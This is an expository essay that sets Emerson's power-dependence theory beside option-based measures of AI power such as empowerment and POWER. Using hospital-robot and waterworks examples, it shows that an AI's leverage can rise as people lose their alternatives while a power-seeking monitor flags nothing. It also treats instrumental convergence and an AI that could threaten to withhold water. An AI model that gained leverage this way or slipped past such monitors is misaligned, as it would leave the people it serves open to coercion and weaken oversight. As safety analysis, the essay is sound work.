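# Power that rests on other people's dependence, and what option-based measures of AI power record of it

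## Two ideas of power: what an agent can do, and what others cannot do without it

Power has been a technical term in research on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 2000s. Researchers who study the safety of AI systems want to know whether such a system could gain power over people, and several of them have written formulas that express an agent's power as a number. (An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings, such as a person, a program or a robot.) In these formulas, an agent has more power the more outcomes it can reach, or the better it could do at many different goals. An older line of work in sociology bases power on what other people need. On that account, a supplier has power over a customer to the extent that the customer wants what it sells and cannot get it from anyone else.

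The two kinds of power usually go together, as with a rich man who can do many things and whose money many people want. But one can change without the other. For example, when one of a town's two doctors retires, the doctor who stays has the same training, surgery and hours, so what she can do as a doctor hasn't changed. However, a patient who fell out with her last year can no longer switch to the other doctor, so she could ask more of him if she chose to.

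### Power to and power over

Political theorists call the ability to do things *power to*, and the ability to get other people to do things *power over*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces power over to Max Weber and Robert Dahl. Weber defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship could carry out his will despite resistance, and Dahl held that A has power over B insofar as A can make B do what B otherwise wouldn't. Thomas Hobbes and Hanna Pitkin instead understood power as power to. Hobbes defined it as a person's present means to some future good, and Pitkin pointed out that the word descends from the French and Latin for "to be able".

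A person can have one kind of power without the other. *Three Notions of “Power”*, a forum post, gives the example of Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer who deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox in 1774 because he knew that it protected milkmaids from smallpox. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year. He commanded a country but could do nothing about the disease, whereas Jesty could protect his family from it despite commanding almost nobody.

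Theorists disagree about how the two ideas fit together. Steven Lukes and Amy Allen treat "power over" as one kind of "power to", the capacity to impose one's will on others. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that they are different concepts and that no single account should try to merge them. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that "power to" is itself a matter of social relations, which would make the two ideas aspects of one concept.

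Whether power over others is a kind of ability affects how power can be measured. If it is, a complete list of what an agent can do includes whatever it could get people to do, so a good enough count of its options should reflect its power over them. If it is something separate, no count of options will capture it. The AI formulas have definite inputs, so one can calculate what they measure without first settling the philosophical question.

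### Emerson's theory: power is the other party's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson criticized his colleagues for treating power as an attribute of a person. They would ask who held power in a community, rank everybody by some criterion, and call the ranking a power structure. But X may dominate Y while deferring to Z, and power relations often cannot be ranked at all. Emerson therefore called the statement "X has power" "vacant" until we specify over whom. He treated power as a property of the relation between two parties, and he left such things as wealth and skill out of his general theory because they may matter a great deal in one relation and not at all in another.

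The theory rests on two definitions, and the first is of *dependence*. B's dependence on A rises with B's "motivational investment" in goals that A mediates, meaning how much B wants things that A can help or hinder B in getting. It falls with the availability of those goals outside the relation. Emerson used the words "directly proportional" and "inversely proportional", but he left how the two factors combine as an empirical question and committed himself only to the directions. He noticed the resemblance to supply and demand but avoided those terms because he wanted the theory to cover friendship and treaties as well as trade. The effort or expense of using an alternative also matters. Another job nearby makes an employee less dependent on his present employer than a job that requires hours of travel.

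The *power* of A over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. If B would rather not work on Saturday and A could get B to do it anyway, A has at least that much power. If A could get B to work every Saturday, A has more power.

An equation joins the two definitions:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

Emerson took as a premise that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. Since he defined power and dependence separately, the premise is a substantive claim about people and could fail in a particular case. Someone may need a thing badly and still refuse to yield to get it. Dependence gives B a reason to yield, and the equation assumes that B acts on that reason.

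The relation runs in both directions, so a second equation gives B's power over A. A's *power advantage* is A's power over B minus B's power over A. In one of his invented examples, a group depends on its most valued member to degree 5, while that member, who would be welcome in other groups, depends on the group to degree 1, so the member's power advantage is 4. Equal dependence brings the advantage to zero but does not remove either party's power. Two people who depend heavily on each other have a great deal of power over each other, even if neither dominates.

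Power in this sense is a potential, which shows only when A makes a demand that runs against what B wants. A lender who has never imposed a harsh term still has power over a builder with no other source of credit. The power also doesn't stay within the domain where the dependence arose. Someone who depends on another person for love and respect may follow that person into crimes he would otherwise have resisted. If the same holds for machines, a hospital that can't do without a scheduling system might give way on matters unrelated to scheduling.

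Emerson's running example is children at play. A and B are each other's only playmates, and they take turns. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate, without any of the children necessarily understanding what is happening. In his equations, A's new option reduces B's power over A and leaves A's power over B unchanged, which gives A the advantage.

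Now change the story. Let A and B each have one other friend at the start, and let B's other friend move away. A's circle is exactly what it was. B depends on A more, so A's power over B has gone up, and nothing about A's own possibilities explains the rise. (B need not put up with this indefinitely. Among the "balancing operations" by which a weaker party can restore the balance are wanting the games less and finding new friends.)

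Emerson used symbols to represent dependence but chose not to say how to measure it. His concepts had to cover playmates, lenders and nations, and he held that one concept could have many operational definitions, even if they gave uncorrelated results in the same setting. Anyone measuring an AI system's power over its users therefore has to decide what counts as need and what counts as an alternative, and can't use the 1962 theory to show that the decision is right.

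Pratto (2015), in *On power and empowerment*, describes the relational view as the predominant approach in social psychology and collects objections to it. One is that someone who cares for an elderly parent controls much of what happens to the parent but need not dominate anybody. Another, made by some scholars, is that defining power through dependence ignores the dependent party's own agency. Pratto proposes calling people empowered when they can achieve their goals, and traces power to a party's capacities together with what its surroundings make possible. This standard is absolute, whereas a comparison within a pair can come out balanced even if both people are starving.

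### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Pratto's proposal is close to the idea behind the AI formulas. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) adopts what philosophers call the dispositional view, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. On this view, money is power because it helps with so many goals, and a physically restrained person has little power because she can pursue hardly any. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent that no longer exists has only one distribution left, the one that follows from its doing nothing.

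Like the sociological theory, this view treats power as a potential that its holder may never use. But assessing an agent's ability to achieve goals means examining the agent and its surroundings, while assessing dependence means examining what alternatives the other party has.

AI researchers had a reason to leave other people out of their definition of power. They worried that an agent with almost any goal would find power useful and would therefore seek it, a claim known as *instrumental convergence*. To examine the claim without knowing the agent's goal, they needed a definition that didn't refer to any particular goal, and it was convenient that it didn't refer to any particular person either. The claim is contested. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that money would serve many of his goals but observes that he still wouldn't rob a bank, since he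 also cares about other people and the law. He argues that the existing theorems fall well short of showing that AI agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Power through dependence can arise whether or not the claim holds, because people can come to depend on a system that has never sought power.

The formulas use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards. Suppose a hospital robot carries supplies.

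- A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. In this small model only the robot's location matters, so there are three states: store room, ward A and ward B.
- An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. The robot can stay where it is or move to either of the other rooms, which takes one minute.
- A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, such as "go to ward B and stay there".
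- A *reward* is a number for each state, and a full set of rewards encodes a goal. Let the robot get 1 for each minute in ward B and 0 anywhere else.
- The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with a discount on rewards that come later.

Suppose a robot starts in the store room and earns a reward of 1 for each minute it spends in ward B, with a discount factor of 0.9 per minute. If it goes to ward B and stays there, it collects 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sums to 9. If it shuttles between the store room and ward B, it collects 0.9 + 0.729 + …, or about 4.7. The best policy gives 9, so 9 is the *optimal value* of the store room for this goal. If the reward is in ward A instead, the optimal value shows how well the robot could do at that goal. Repeating this for many reward functions indicates the range of goals the robot could achieve.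 Some of the AI measures summarise these optimal values, and others measure which states an agent can reach or how strongly its actions affect what happens next.

### The claim to test

The model does not include the patients. If the hospital dismissed porters who could also carry supplies by hand, the wards would depend more on the robot, because they would lose their other way of getting supplies. The robot would still have the same three rooms and the same moves between them, so every value in the calculation would stay the same.

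*Leverage* is the power an AI has over people because of what they would lose without its cooperation, whether or not it ever uses that power. An *alternative* is people's best way of getting the same thing without the AI, taking its costs into account. An *option-based measure* rates an agent's power by the range or value of the outcomes the agent itself can bring about. The claim is that an AI's leverage can grow because people lose their alternatives, without any change in an option-based measure of its power.

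Some recent work on AI treats power as a relation. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, writes about computational systems that exercise power over us by determining what we may know, what we may have and what our options will be. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships (2025)* applies the 1962 theory to assistants that remember their users' commitments and preferences. The assistant can function without the user's memory, but the user increasingly can't manage without the assistant's, especially if the stored history can't be moved to another provider. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)*, an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it but still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. On formal measures, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, remark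 that two well-known methods for limiting an AI's side effects quantify what its actions foreclose from the AI's own perspective and do not measure what humans are able to do.

Leverage need not be bad. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) repeats Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. The coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them.

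An AI system holds leverage of its own only if it can withhold what it supplies and make its cooperation conditional on something. The parties in Emerson's theory are persons and groups, and his definition of power assumes a party that could make a demand. The hospital robot can neither ask for anything nor refuse to work, so if dismissing the porters gave anyone leverage, it was the company that can switch the robot off.

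Once a system can do that, the defender of the option-based measures has a good reply. If the wards would now agree to things they would have refused while the porters were there, the system can bring about outcomes it could not before, and a proper count of its options should go up. The three-room model leaves this out only because it doesn't include the staff. A larger model would include people in the rule that determines which state follows which, and the modeller would have to decide how they behave. They might follow a fixed script whatever the system does, or weigh its demands against what they could get elsewhere. The option count can stay flat in the first kind of model and rise in the second, even though the hospital and the missing porters are the same.

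## What empowerment, POWER, attainable utility and reachability compute

All four measures start from a model like the hospital robot's, with a list of states, a list of actions and a *transition rule*. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action. In the hospital model every move succeeds, so those probabilities are all 0 or 1. Each measure also requires one more ingredient, such as a sensor, a set of goals or a target state.

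### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, observe that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and look for a number that captures this kind of preparedness in animals and robots with no particular task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe such a measure, which they had introduced in 2005. They treat the world as a communication channel from an agent's actions to its own sensors, and measure how many bits the agent could send through it.

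The calculation begins with a horizon of n steps. For every sequence of n actions, the transition rule determines how likely each later observation is. Now suppose the agent picks its sequence at random. The *mutual information* between sequence and observation is the number of bits that the observation reveals about the sequence. It depends on how the agent randomises, so we take the randomisation that makes it largest. Information theorists call this maximum the *channel capacity*, and *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* gives the formula in the following form, where A is the sequence of actions and O the later observation:

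Empowerment = max over P(A) of I(A; O)

The randomisation is only for scoring the situation, and the agent may do the same thing every day. Klyubin and colleagues compare the method with removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell that remains.

If each sequence of actions leads to exactly one observation, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can produce. The hospital robot can be in any of three rooms a minute from now, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it could be in only one room, its empowerment would be 0. Noise lowers empowerment. A robot with two commands, "ward A" and "ward B", has 1 bit if they always work, but about 0.53 bits if faulty steering swaps them one time in ten.

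An agent's empowerment depends on what it can sense as well as what it can do. If the robot can detect only whether it is in the store room or on a ward, its empowerment falls to 1 bit, although it moves as freely as before. Klyubin and colleagues intend this, because they count an agent's influence only as far as the agent itself perceives it and set aside what other agents would notice. So if an AI system changes people's lives in ways its sensors don't detect, those changes add nothing to its empowerment. A perfect sensor of continuous quantities would distinguish infinitely many outcomes, so *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor to keep empowerment finite.

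Empowerment also depends on the horizon n. In an open grid it grows only logarithmically with n, and it jumps when n is large enough for the agent to reach an object it could manipulate. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary, and they construct a small environment where empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never settles as n grows. They also object that empowerment ignores what happens on the way. Suppose a robot passes through one of two corridors and ends up in one of two wards. In one building each corridor leads to its own ward, and in another either corridor leads to either ward. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings at every horizon because it counts only the final observation, even though the robot in the second building can choose its corridor and its ward independently.

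One remedy is to count whole paths instead of endpoints, which gives 1 bit for the first building and 2 bits for the connected one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of this approach and also lets the agent react to what it sees along the way, whereas Klyubin and colleagues had the agent fix its actions in advance.

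### POWER

POWER uses goals where empowerment uses sensors. It starts from the optimal value of a state and averages it over many reward functions. Turner and colleagues make two corrections to this average. They subtract the reward for the starting state, over which the agent has no control, and they rescale the rest so that it doesn't grow without limit when the agent cares about the distant future. With γ for the discount factor, R for a reward function and V*(s) for the optimal value of state s under R, the definition is:

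POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

In the worked cases, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent at a dead end stays there forever and receives that state's reward at every step, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. If the agent can settle in either of two states, it chooses the one with the higher reward, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3.

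If an agent can move in one step to any of n states and stay there, its POWER is the average of the largest of n draws. The largest draw is below x only if all n are below x, which has probability xⁿ, so the average is n/(n + 1). The hospital robot has three rooms to settle in, so its POWER is 3/4. Each additional option raises POWER by less than the one before, with the second adding 1/6 and the eleventh adding 1/132.

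A state adds less to POWER if the agent can't stay there. Suppose a robot can stay in the store room or visit a ward, but has to return from the ward after a minute because there is nowhere to park. With a discount factor of 0.9, its POWER in the store room is about 0.59, between the values for one lasting option and two.

The definition also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. For such cases Turner and colleagues replace the best policy with the best one the agent knows about. Their example has five final states, two of which can each be reached only by a single action among an astronomical number of others. If rewards are uniformly distributed, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the states scores 3/4, and one that knows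 how to reach all five scores 5/6. The agent's POWER in this sense grows as it learns, even if its surroundings don't change.

The best-known result about POWER is a theorem about which actions are optimal. Suppose the hospital robot has a fourth state, "off", which it can enter but never leave. If a goal gives each state a different reward, those rewards can be shuffled among the states in 24 ways. The off state gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, so in the other 18 a robot that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid it. The theorem generalises this count. Suppose the lasting outcomes available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after another, and neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes. Then, whatever the goal, the choice that leads to more outcomes is optimal for at least as many shuffles as the other. That choice also tends to give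 the agent more POWER, but more POWER doesn't always make an action optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of goals because it is a detour for most goals.

Critics hold that the results depend heavily on the assumed distribution over goals. Counting shuffles gives them all the same weight, including those that no designer would choose. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this "designer neutrality" and says that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, attributes a similar criticism to Tarsney and avoids the problem by defining power without any distribution over goals. Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. Their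 results don't require uncertainty about the agent's goal, since they hold for the shuffles of any single reward function. But they concede in a footnote that some shuffles may be more likely than others, and acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that designers may find it hard to specify one that doesn't reward seeking power in harmful ways. That may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorem doesn't prove.

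### Attainable utility and reachability

Attainable utility is the optimal value for one chosen goal, without averaging over goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it this way and describes a state by a list of these values, one for each of several reward functions. For the goal of being in ward B, the robot's attainable utility is 9 when it is in the store room, as calculated earlier, and 10 when it is already in ward B.

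The list can also describe an action. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), each entry is the value of taking that action now and pursuing the goal in question from then on. Suppose the robot's three goals are to be in the store room, in ward A and in ward B. If it starts in the store room and waits there for a minute, its list is (10, 8.1, 8.1). If it goes to ward B, the list is (9.1, 8.1, 9). If the door of ward B locked behind it for good, going there would give (1, 0, 9), because the robot could no longer reach the store room or ward A. Papers such as *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) use these lists to penalise side effects, but attainable utility is only the value, without any penalty.

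Reachability replaces the goal with a target state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it through the number of steps N that an agent needs to get from one state to another:

Reachability = max over policies of the average of γᴺ

An agent already at the target needs no steps and scores 1. The robot in the store room needs one step to ward B and scores 0.9, and a room two steps away would score 0.81. If the agent never arrives, N is infinite and the term is 0. Without discounting, reachability is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching the target. Suppose the only way to the roof is a lift that works half the time and otherwise traps the robot for good. The roof's reachability is 0.5 without discounting, and 0.45 with a discount factor of 0.9 if the ride takes a minute.

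If the agent can stay at the target, reachability is attainable utility multiplied by a constant. A goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step at the target has an optimal value of γᴺ/(1 − γ) when the trip takes N steps. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives the reachability, γᴺ, so the robot's 9 for ward B becomes 0.9. Krakovna and colleagues also have a graded version, which gives partial credit for states that resemble the target. This is useful because a large world hardly ever returns to exactly the same state.

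### The futures an agent can bring about

All four measures can be understood as summaries of one object, the set of futures that an agent can induce. Oberman describes a future by the shares of discounted time that the agent spends in each state and on each action there. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a robot that leaves the store room at once and stays in ward B spends 10% of its discounted time in the store room and 90% in ward B. Each policy produces one such set of shares (an average, if chance is involved), and together these make up the set of futures. The value of a future for any goal can be calculated from its shares. If ward B gives a reward of 1 per minute, its 90% share contributes 0.9, and dividing by 1 − γ gives the familiar 9.

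We can use these sets to compare power without choosing any goals. Oberman counts one situation as at least as powerful as another if its set of futures contains the other's. This is true exactly when its optimal value is at least as high for every goal. If someone takes away the robot's move to ward B, for example, its new set of futures lies inside the original one, so the robot can't do better than before at any goal.

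A measure is *monotone* if it never falls when the set of futures grows. Oberman counts POWER and empowerment as monotone. Attainable utility and reachability are also monotone, since each is a maximum, and adding futures can't lower a maximum. A monotone measure therefore never ranks a set below one of its subsets, but it can rank them equally. In the two buildings with corridors, connecting the corridors adds futures and removes none, but endpoint empowerment remains at 1 bit. POWER rises slightly, from about 0.65 to 0.67 with a discount factor of 0.9.

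Often neither set contains the other. Oberman gives the example of a rich person who is housebound and a poor person who can go anywhere. In such cases the ranking depends on the measure. Suppose robot X can settle in either of two rooms, while robot Y can choose among three rooms but has to return to its dock every other minute. Y has more one-step empowerment (1.58 bits to X's 1 bit). If later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, X has more POWER (about 0.67 to Y's 0.63).

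Even the same robot is hard to compare across two rooms with this method. Every future that starts in the store room includes a first minute there, and futures that start in ward A don't, so neither set of futures contains the other. The method works best for comparing one starting state under two transition rules. That is the comparison we need for dependence, where the AI is the same as before and something around it has changed.

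Oberman built on the set of futures partly because he saw flaws in both of the better-known measures, POWER and empowerment. POWER mixes control with luck. If a state gives a high reward whatever the agent does, the agent has high POWER there but no ability to steer. Even the dead end, where the agent has no choices, has a POWER of 1/2 under uniform rewards, while its empowerment is 0. Empowerment is calculated without reference to what anyone wants, so we can't tell from a two-bit loss whether a person has lost something she cared about.

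### Where other people appear in the calculation

None of the definitions represents other people separately. Suppose a nurse at the door of ward B opens it half the time when the robot asks, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The modeller represents her by changing the transition rule so that a move to ward B succeeds with probability 0.5. The table gives the results for a robot in the store room, with a discount factor of 0.9 and uniform random rewards for POWER.

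| Measure | Door always opens | Door opens half the time | Door never opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over one minute | 1.58 bits | 1.17 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Attainable utility of being in ward B | 9 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Reachability of ward B | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0 |

POWER hardly changes in the middle column because a robot that wants to be in ward B needs only two attempts on average to get in, and can then stay. More importantly, a faulty automatic door that opens half the time would produce the same column. The nurse may open the door because she likes the robot, because her manager told her to, or because she will have no bandages otherwise. How much the robot, or whoever controls it, could demand from her depends greatly on the reason, but the model includes only the 0.5 probability that the door opens.

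Empowerment treats other agents in the same way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* considers a person who shares an environment with a robot. To calculate the person's empowerment, it takes the robot's policy as given and averages over the robot's actions, so the robot becomes part of the channel between what the person does and what happens next. When we calculate an AI's empowerment, the people are part of the channel. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* gives a simple example of how much other agents can matter, using a lattice of sites that each point up or down. If a site's neighbours lean one way, flipping the site reverses what it senses, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If its neighbours are evenly split, flipping it changes nothing and its empowerment is 0, although it has the same two actions.

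Some of the original illustrations of empowerment depend on how others behave. Klyubin and colleagues say that money gives a person more options, and that high social status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. Money gives options only where shopkeepers accept it, and status only where other chimpanzees defer. If the modeller has put these reactions in the transition rule beforehand, the resulting options count as the agent's own.

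*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes that the single-agent formula for empowerment doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents. The original definition of POWER also has only one agent, though researchers have since extended it to several. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

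Suppose the hospital dismisses its porters, leaving the nurse with no other source of bandages, and the nurse starts opening the door every time. If the modeller raises the probability that the nurse opens the door from 0.5 to 1, all four numbers in the middle column rise to match the left column. Otherwise, the table doesn't change.

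## Cases in which an AI gains leverage while its own options stay the same

Suppose an AI system runs a small town's waterworks and decides at the start of each week whether to run the plant or stop it. The plant's water is worth 10 a week to the town. The town also has an old plant that its operators can run by hand, which could supply water worth 9 a week after subtracting the extra cost of chemicals and overtime. If the AI stopped its plant, the town would switch to the manual one and lose 1 a week.

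Then the council closes the manual plant to save money. The AI still has the same software, the same pumps and the same two choices. But if it stopped now, the town would have no water and would lose 10 a week.

The *withdrawal loss* is the best the town can do with the AI's cooperation minus the best it can do without it. The closure has raised it from 1 to 10. Emerson's theory implies that the town now depends more on the AI, since it wants water as much as before and can get less of it elsewhere. The theory gives only the direction of the change, and the tenfold increase comes from measuring dependence by the withdrawal loss.

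### The AI's scores before and after the closure

The model gives the AI two states, "running" and "stopped", and the AI can move between them or stay in either. Every action has one certain result, so empowerment is again the logarithm of the number of reachable states. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates the proof by Salge and colleagues, in which the agent attains this value by picking one action for each reachable state and choosing among those actions with equal probability.

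If the AI tosses a fair coin and runs the plant on heads, anyone who looks at the plant learns how the coin fell. That is 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can carry. The result is the same whether or not the manual plant is open. A longer horizon doesn't change it, since after fifty weeks the plant is still either running or stopped. If we count whole histories instead, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* does, a ten-week window contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories of running and stopping, which is 10 bits both before and after the manual plant closes.

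The AI's POWER is 2/3 both before and after it gains leverage, the average of the larger of two uniform draws between 0 and 1. Attainable utility and reachability don't change either, because they depend only on the moves between the same two states.

The AI can induce the same set of futures before and after the manual plant closes. By Oberman's comparison it is therefore neither more nor less powerful, and any measure calculated from that set, however sophisticated, must give the same value both times. The designers of empowerment wanted a similar property. Salge and colleagues count it as an advantage that empowerment is "local", meaning that it can be calculated from the agent's own surroundings without knowledge of the whole system. This suits a robot that has only its own sensors, but a local measure can leave out the manual plant.

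A monitor that checked for power-seeking actions would flag neither running the plant nor stopping it. Turner and colleagues compare actions by the average POWER of the states they lead to, and both actions lead to a state with POWER of 2/3.

### Other ways for the town to lose its alternative

Someone has to decide to close a plant, but an AI can gain the same leverage without a decision if a competitor fails, people forget skills, or the town's needs grow.

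Suppose the town never had a manual plant but could buy water worth 9 from a company across the river. If the company goes bankrupt, the withdrawal loss again rises from 1 to 10. The effect is more abrupt when the suppliers are equally good. Suppose three plants, each with its own AI and owner, can each supply the whole town with water worth 10. If any one of them stopped, the town would buy from another and lose nothing. After one plant shuts down, the loss from either of the others stopping is still 0. After a second shuts down, the loss from the last one stopping jumps to 10. A town that tracked only the number of suppliers would see a steady decline from three to one, even though the last supplier gained all its leverage at the second shutdown.

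Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, proves a related result in a model of bargaining between humans and AI. He considers the opposite case, in which humans supply something the AI needs. If the AI can buy it from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no deal. This holds however much the AI depends on the input, since a buyer pays for a seller's cooperation only if it can't get the same thing from someone else. The reasoning doesn't depend on which side is the AI, so it should also apply to AIs that sell water to people. The town may be unable to live without water and still not have to make concessions to any particular supplier, provided the suppliers compete. Mohseni's example of a seller that can't be undercut is a coalition that jointly controls the input. If the three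 plants acted as one, the town would stand to lose 10 from the beginning.

In the next case, the town keeps its manual pumps and lists them as the backup in its emergency plan, but the operators haven't run them since the AI took over. Suppose the operators could still supply water worth 6 after three years, but only 2 after ten, when the most experienced of them have retired. The withdrawal loss rises from 1 to 4 and then to 8, though nobody has decided to increase it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this process *enfeeblement* and attributes it to many small decisions to delegate, each of which makes it slightly harder to act independently. It describes a feedback loop in which people who have lost some ability rely on AI more, and so lose ability faster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also allows for people losing control through accumulated dependence with no decisive incident,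 but cautions that delegation alone doesn't establish such an outcome, because people may keep ways of replacing the system. The numbers here are only an illustration, and how fast people really lose such skills is an empirical question. The town could check its own case by running the manual plant for a week every year, which would also slow the loss of skill.

An alternative can also remain available but become harder to switch to. Suppose the AI holds ten years of valve settings and leak records in a form that no other operator can read. If relearning the pipes costs the town 3 a week, the value of the rival's water falls from 9 to 6, and the withdrawal loss rises from 1 to 4. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* describes assistants whose users face the same problem when they change provider.

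The same paper mentions users who come to believe that they can't manage without the AI. If the operators could still supply water worth 9 but the council is convinced that they can't, the withdrawal loss is 1, yet the council would give way as if it were 10. On Emerson's definition, the AI's power would depend on what the council believes, because belief determines how far the council resists. The withdrawal loss measures what the town would actually lose, which can be more or less than the council believes. A council that trusts an untested emergency plan, for example, will resist more than its actual loss would justify.

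The remaining cause is growth in need, the other variable in Emerson's definition of dependence. Suppose a dairy opens and families move in, raising the value of the AI's water to 20 a week. If the manual plant could expand in proportion, its water would be worth 18, and the withdrawal loss would double to 2. If the manual plant already runs at its limit and its water is still worth 9, the loss rises to 11. In the second case, the town's alternative is as good as before, but the town depends on the AI more because it has outgrown that alternative.

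In all these cases, the AI runs the pumps every week and does nothing to gain power. Its scores stay at 1 bit and 2/3.

The AI's scores also don't show how much the closure has left the town to lose if the AI stops. Mohseni distinguishes what a party would have had if it had never met the other party from what it would have if they failed to reach an agreement. Before the AI came, the town had water worth 9 a week. It now has water worth 10, but with the manual plant closed, it would have none if the AI stopped. An agreement that left it with water worth 4 would be better than no agreement but much worse than never having had the AI.

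### More options with less leverage, and few options with a great deal

An AI's options can also grow while its leverage shrinks. With the manual plant closed, the withdrawal loss starts at 10. An upgrade then lets the AI choose among 16 settings of flow and pressure, eight times as many options as before, each of which it can hold indefinitely. Its empowerment over one week rises from 1 bit to 4, and its POWER rises from 2/3 to 16/17, or about 0.94. In the same year the next town finishes a pipeline that can deliver water worth 9.5, so the town the AI serves would now lose only 0.5 if the AI stopped.

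This result depends on what the new settings are. In Mohseni's model, humans have two sources of leverage over an AI: its need for what they supply and the costs they could impose on it if bargaining failed. An AI could have both kinds of leverage over people too. If one of the 16 settings would contaminate the pipeline, the town would have a great deal to fear from the AI despite its new supplier. But this leverage would come from the AI's ability to do harm, and the AI could have it even if the town needed nothing from it. The option count would not reflect this leverage, because 16 settings score 4 bits whether all are harmless or one contaminates the water.

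For the reverse case, suppose the town's only water source is a spring that sometimes turns toxic, and only one AI can tell when. Cautious engineers put the AI on a sealed computer with no network connection, and its only output is a lamp that it lights if this week's water is safe. People drink only when the lamp is lit. The AI can turn the lamp on or leave it off, so it has 1 bit of empowerment and POWER of 2/3, as few options as the plant AI had at the start. Yet if it leaves the lamp off when the water is safe, the town loses 10.

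Restricting an AI's outputs limits what it can do to people directly, but not what they lose if the output stops and they can't get it elsewhere. The AI can withhold the output unless its last choice is removed. If the engineers wired the lamp to stay on permanently, the AI would have 0 bits and couldn't withhold anything, but the lamp would be useless. So for an AI to gain leverage through dependence, it must be able to stop the output, but beyond that, the number of options it has is a poor guide to its leverage.

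| Case | Outcomes the AI can choose from | Empowerment over one week | POWER | Town's weekly loss if the AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual plant open | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 |
| Manual plant closed | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 10 |
| Operators out of practice for ten years | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 8 |
| Town outgrows the manual plant | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 11 |
| Upgraded AI, pipeline from the next town | 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 | 0.5 |
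| Sealed AI with one lamp | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 10 (in a safe week) |

### What the cases assume

In these cases, the AI's options stay the same because the town follows a fixed script and the AI has no way to make demands. The town uses the AI's water when it comes and the best alternative when it doesn't. The AI can stop the plant, but it can't tell the council its conditions for restarting it.

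Researchers give the other agents fixed scripts because measuring what one agent can achieve among others requires some assumption about what the others will do. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, gives the example of someone working on a team project. How well she can do depends on whether her teammates carry out her wishes, sabotage her or pursue their own goals. His definition therefore fixes a strategy for every other player and defines a player's POWER as the best she could do against those strategies, averaged over her possible goals. A commenter objected that this leaves the hard problem of working out the other players' strategies. In the same discussion Turner, who supervised the project, acknowledged a kind of power that the definition leaves out. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who can convince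 the other that he will tear off his own steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Turner considered this an intriguing problem but outside the project's scope. An AI that could credibly threaten to stop the water supply would have much the same kind of power.

As with the hospital robot, if an AI can't make demands, the leverage belongs to whoever controls it, which could be the company that owns the plant or anyone who stole its passwords. Mohseni says that in his own model, too, if the AI is a tool without goals, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. From the day the manual plant closes, those people can threaten the town with a loss of 10, and a measure based only on the AI's options can't record that leverage.

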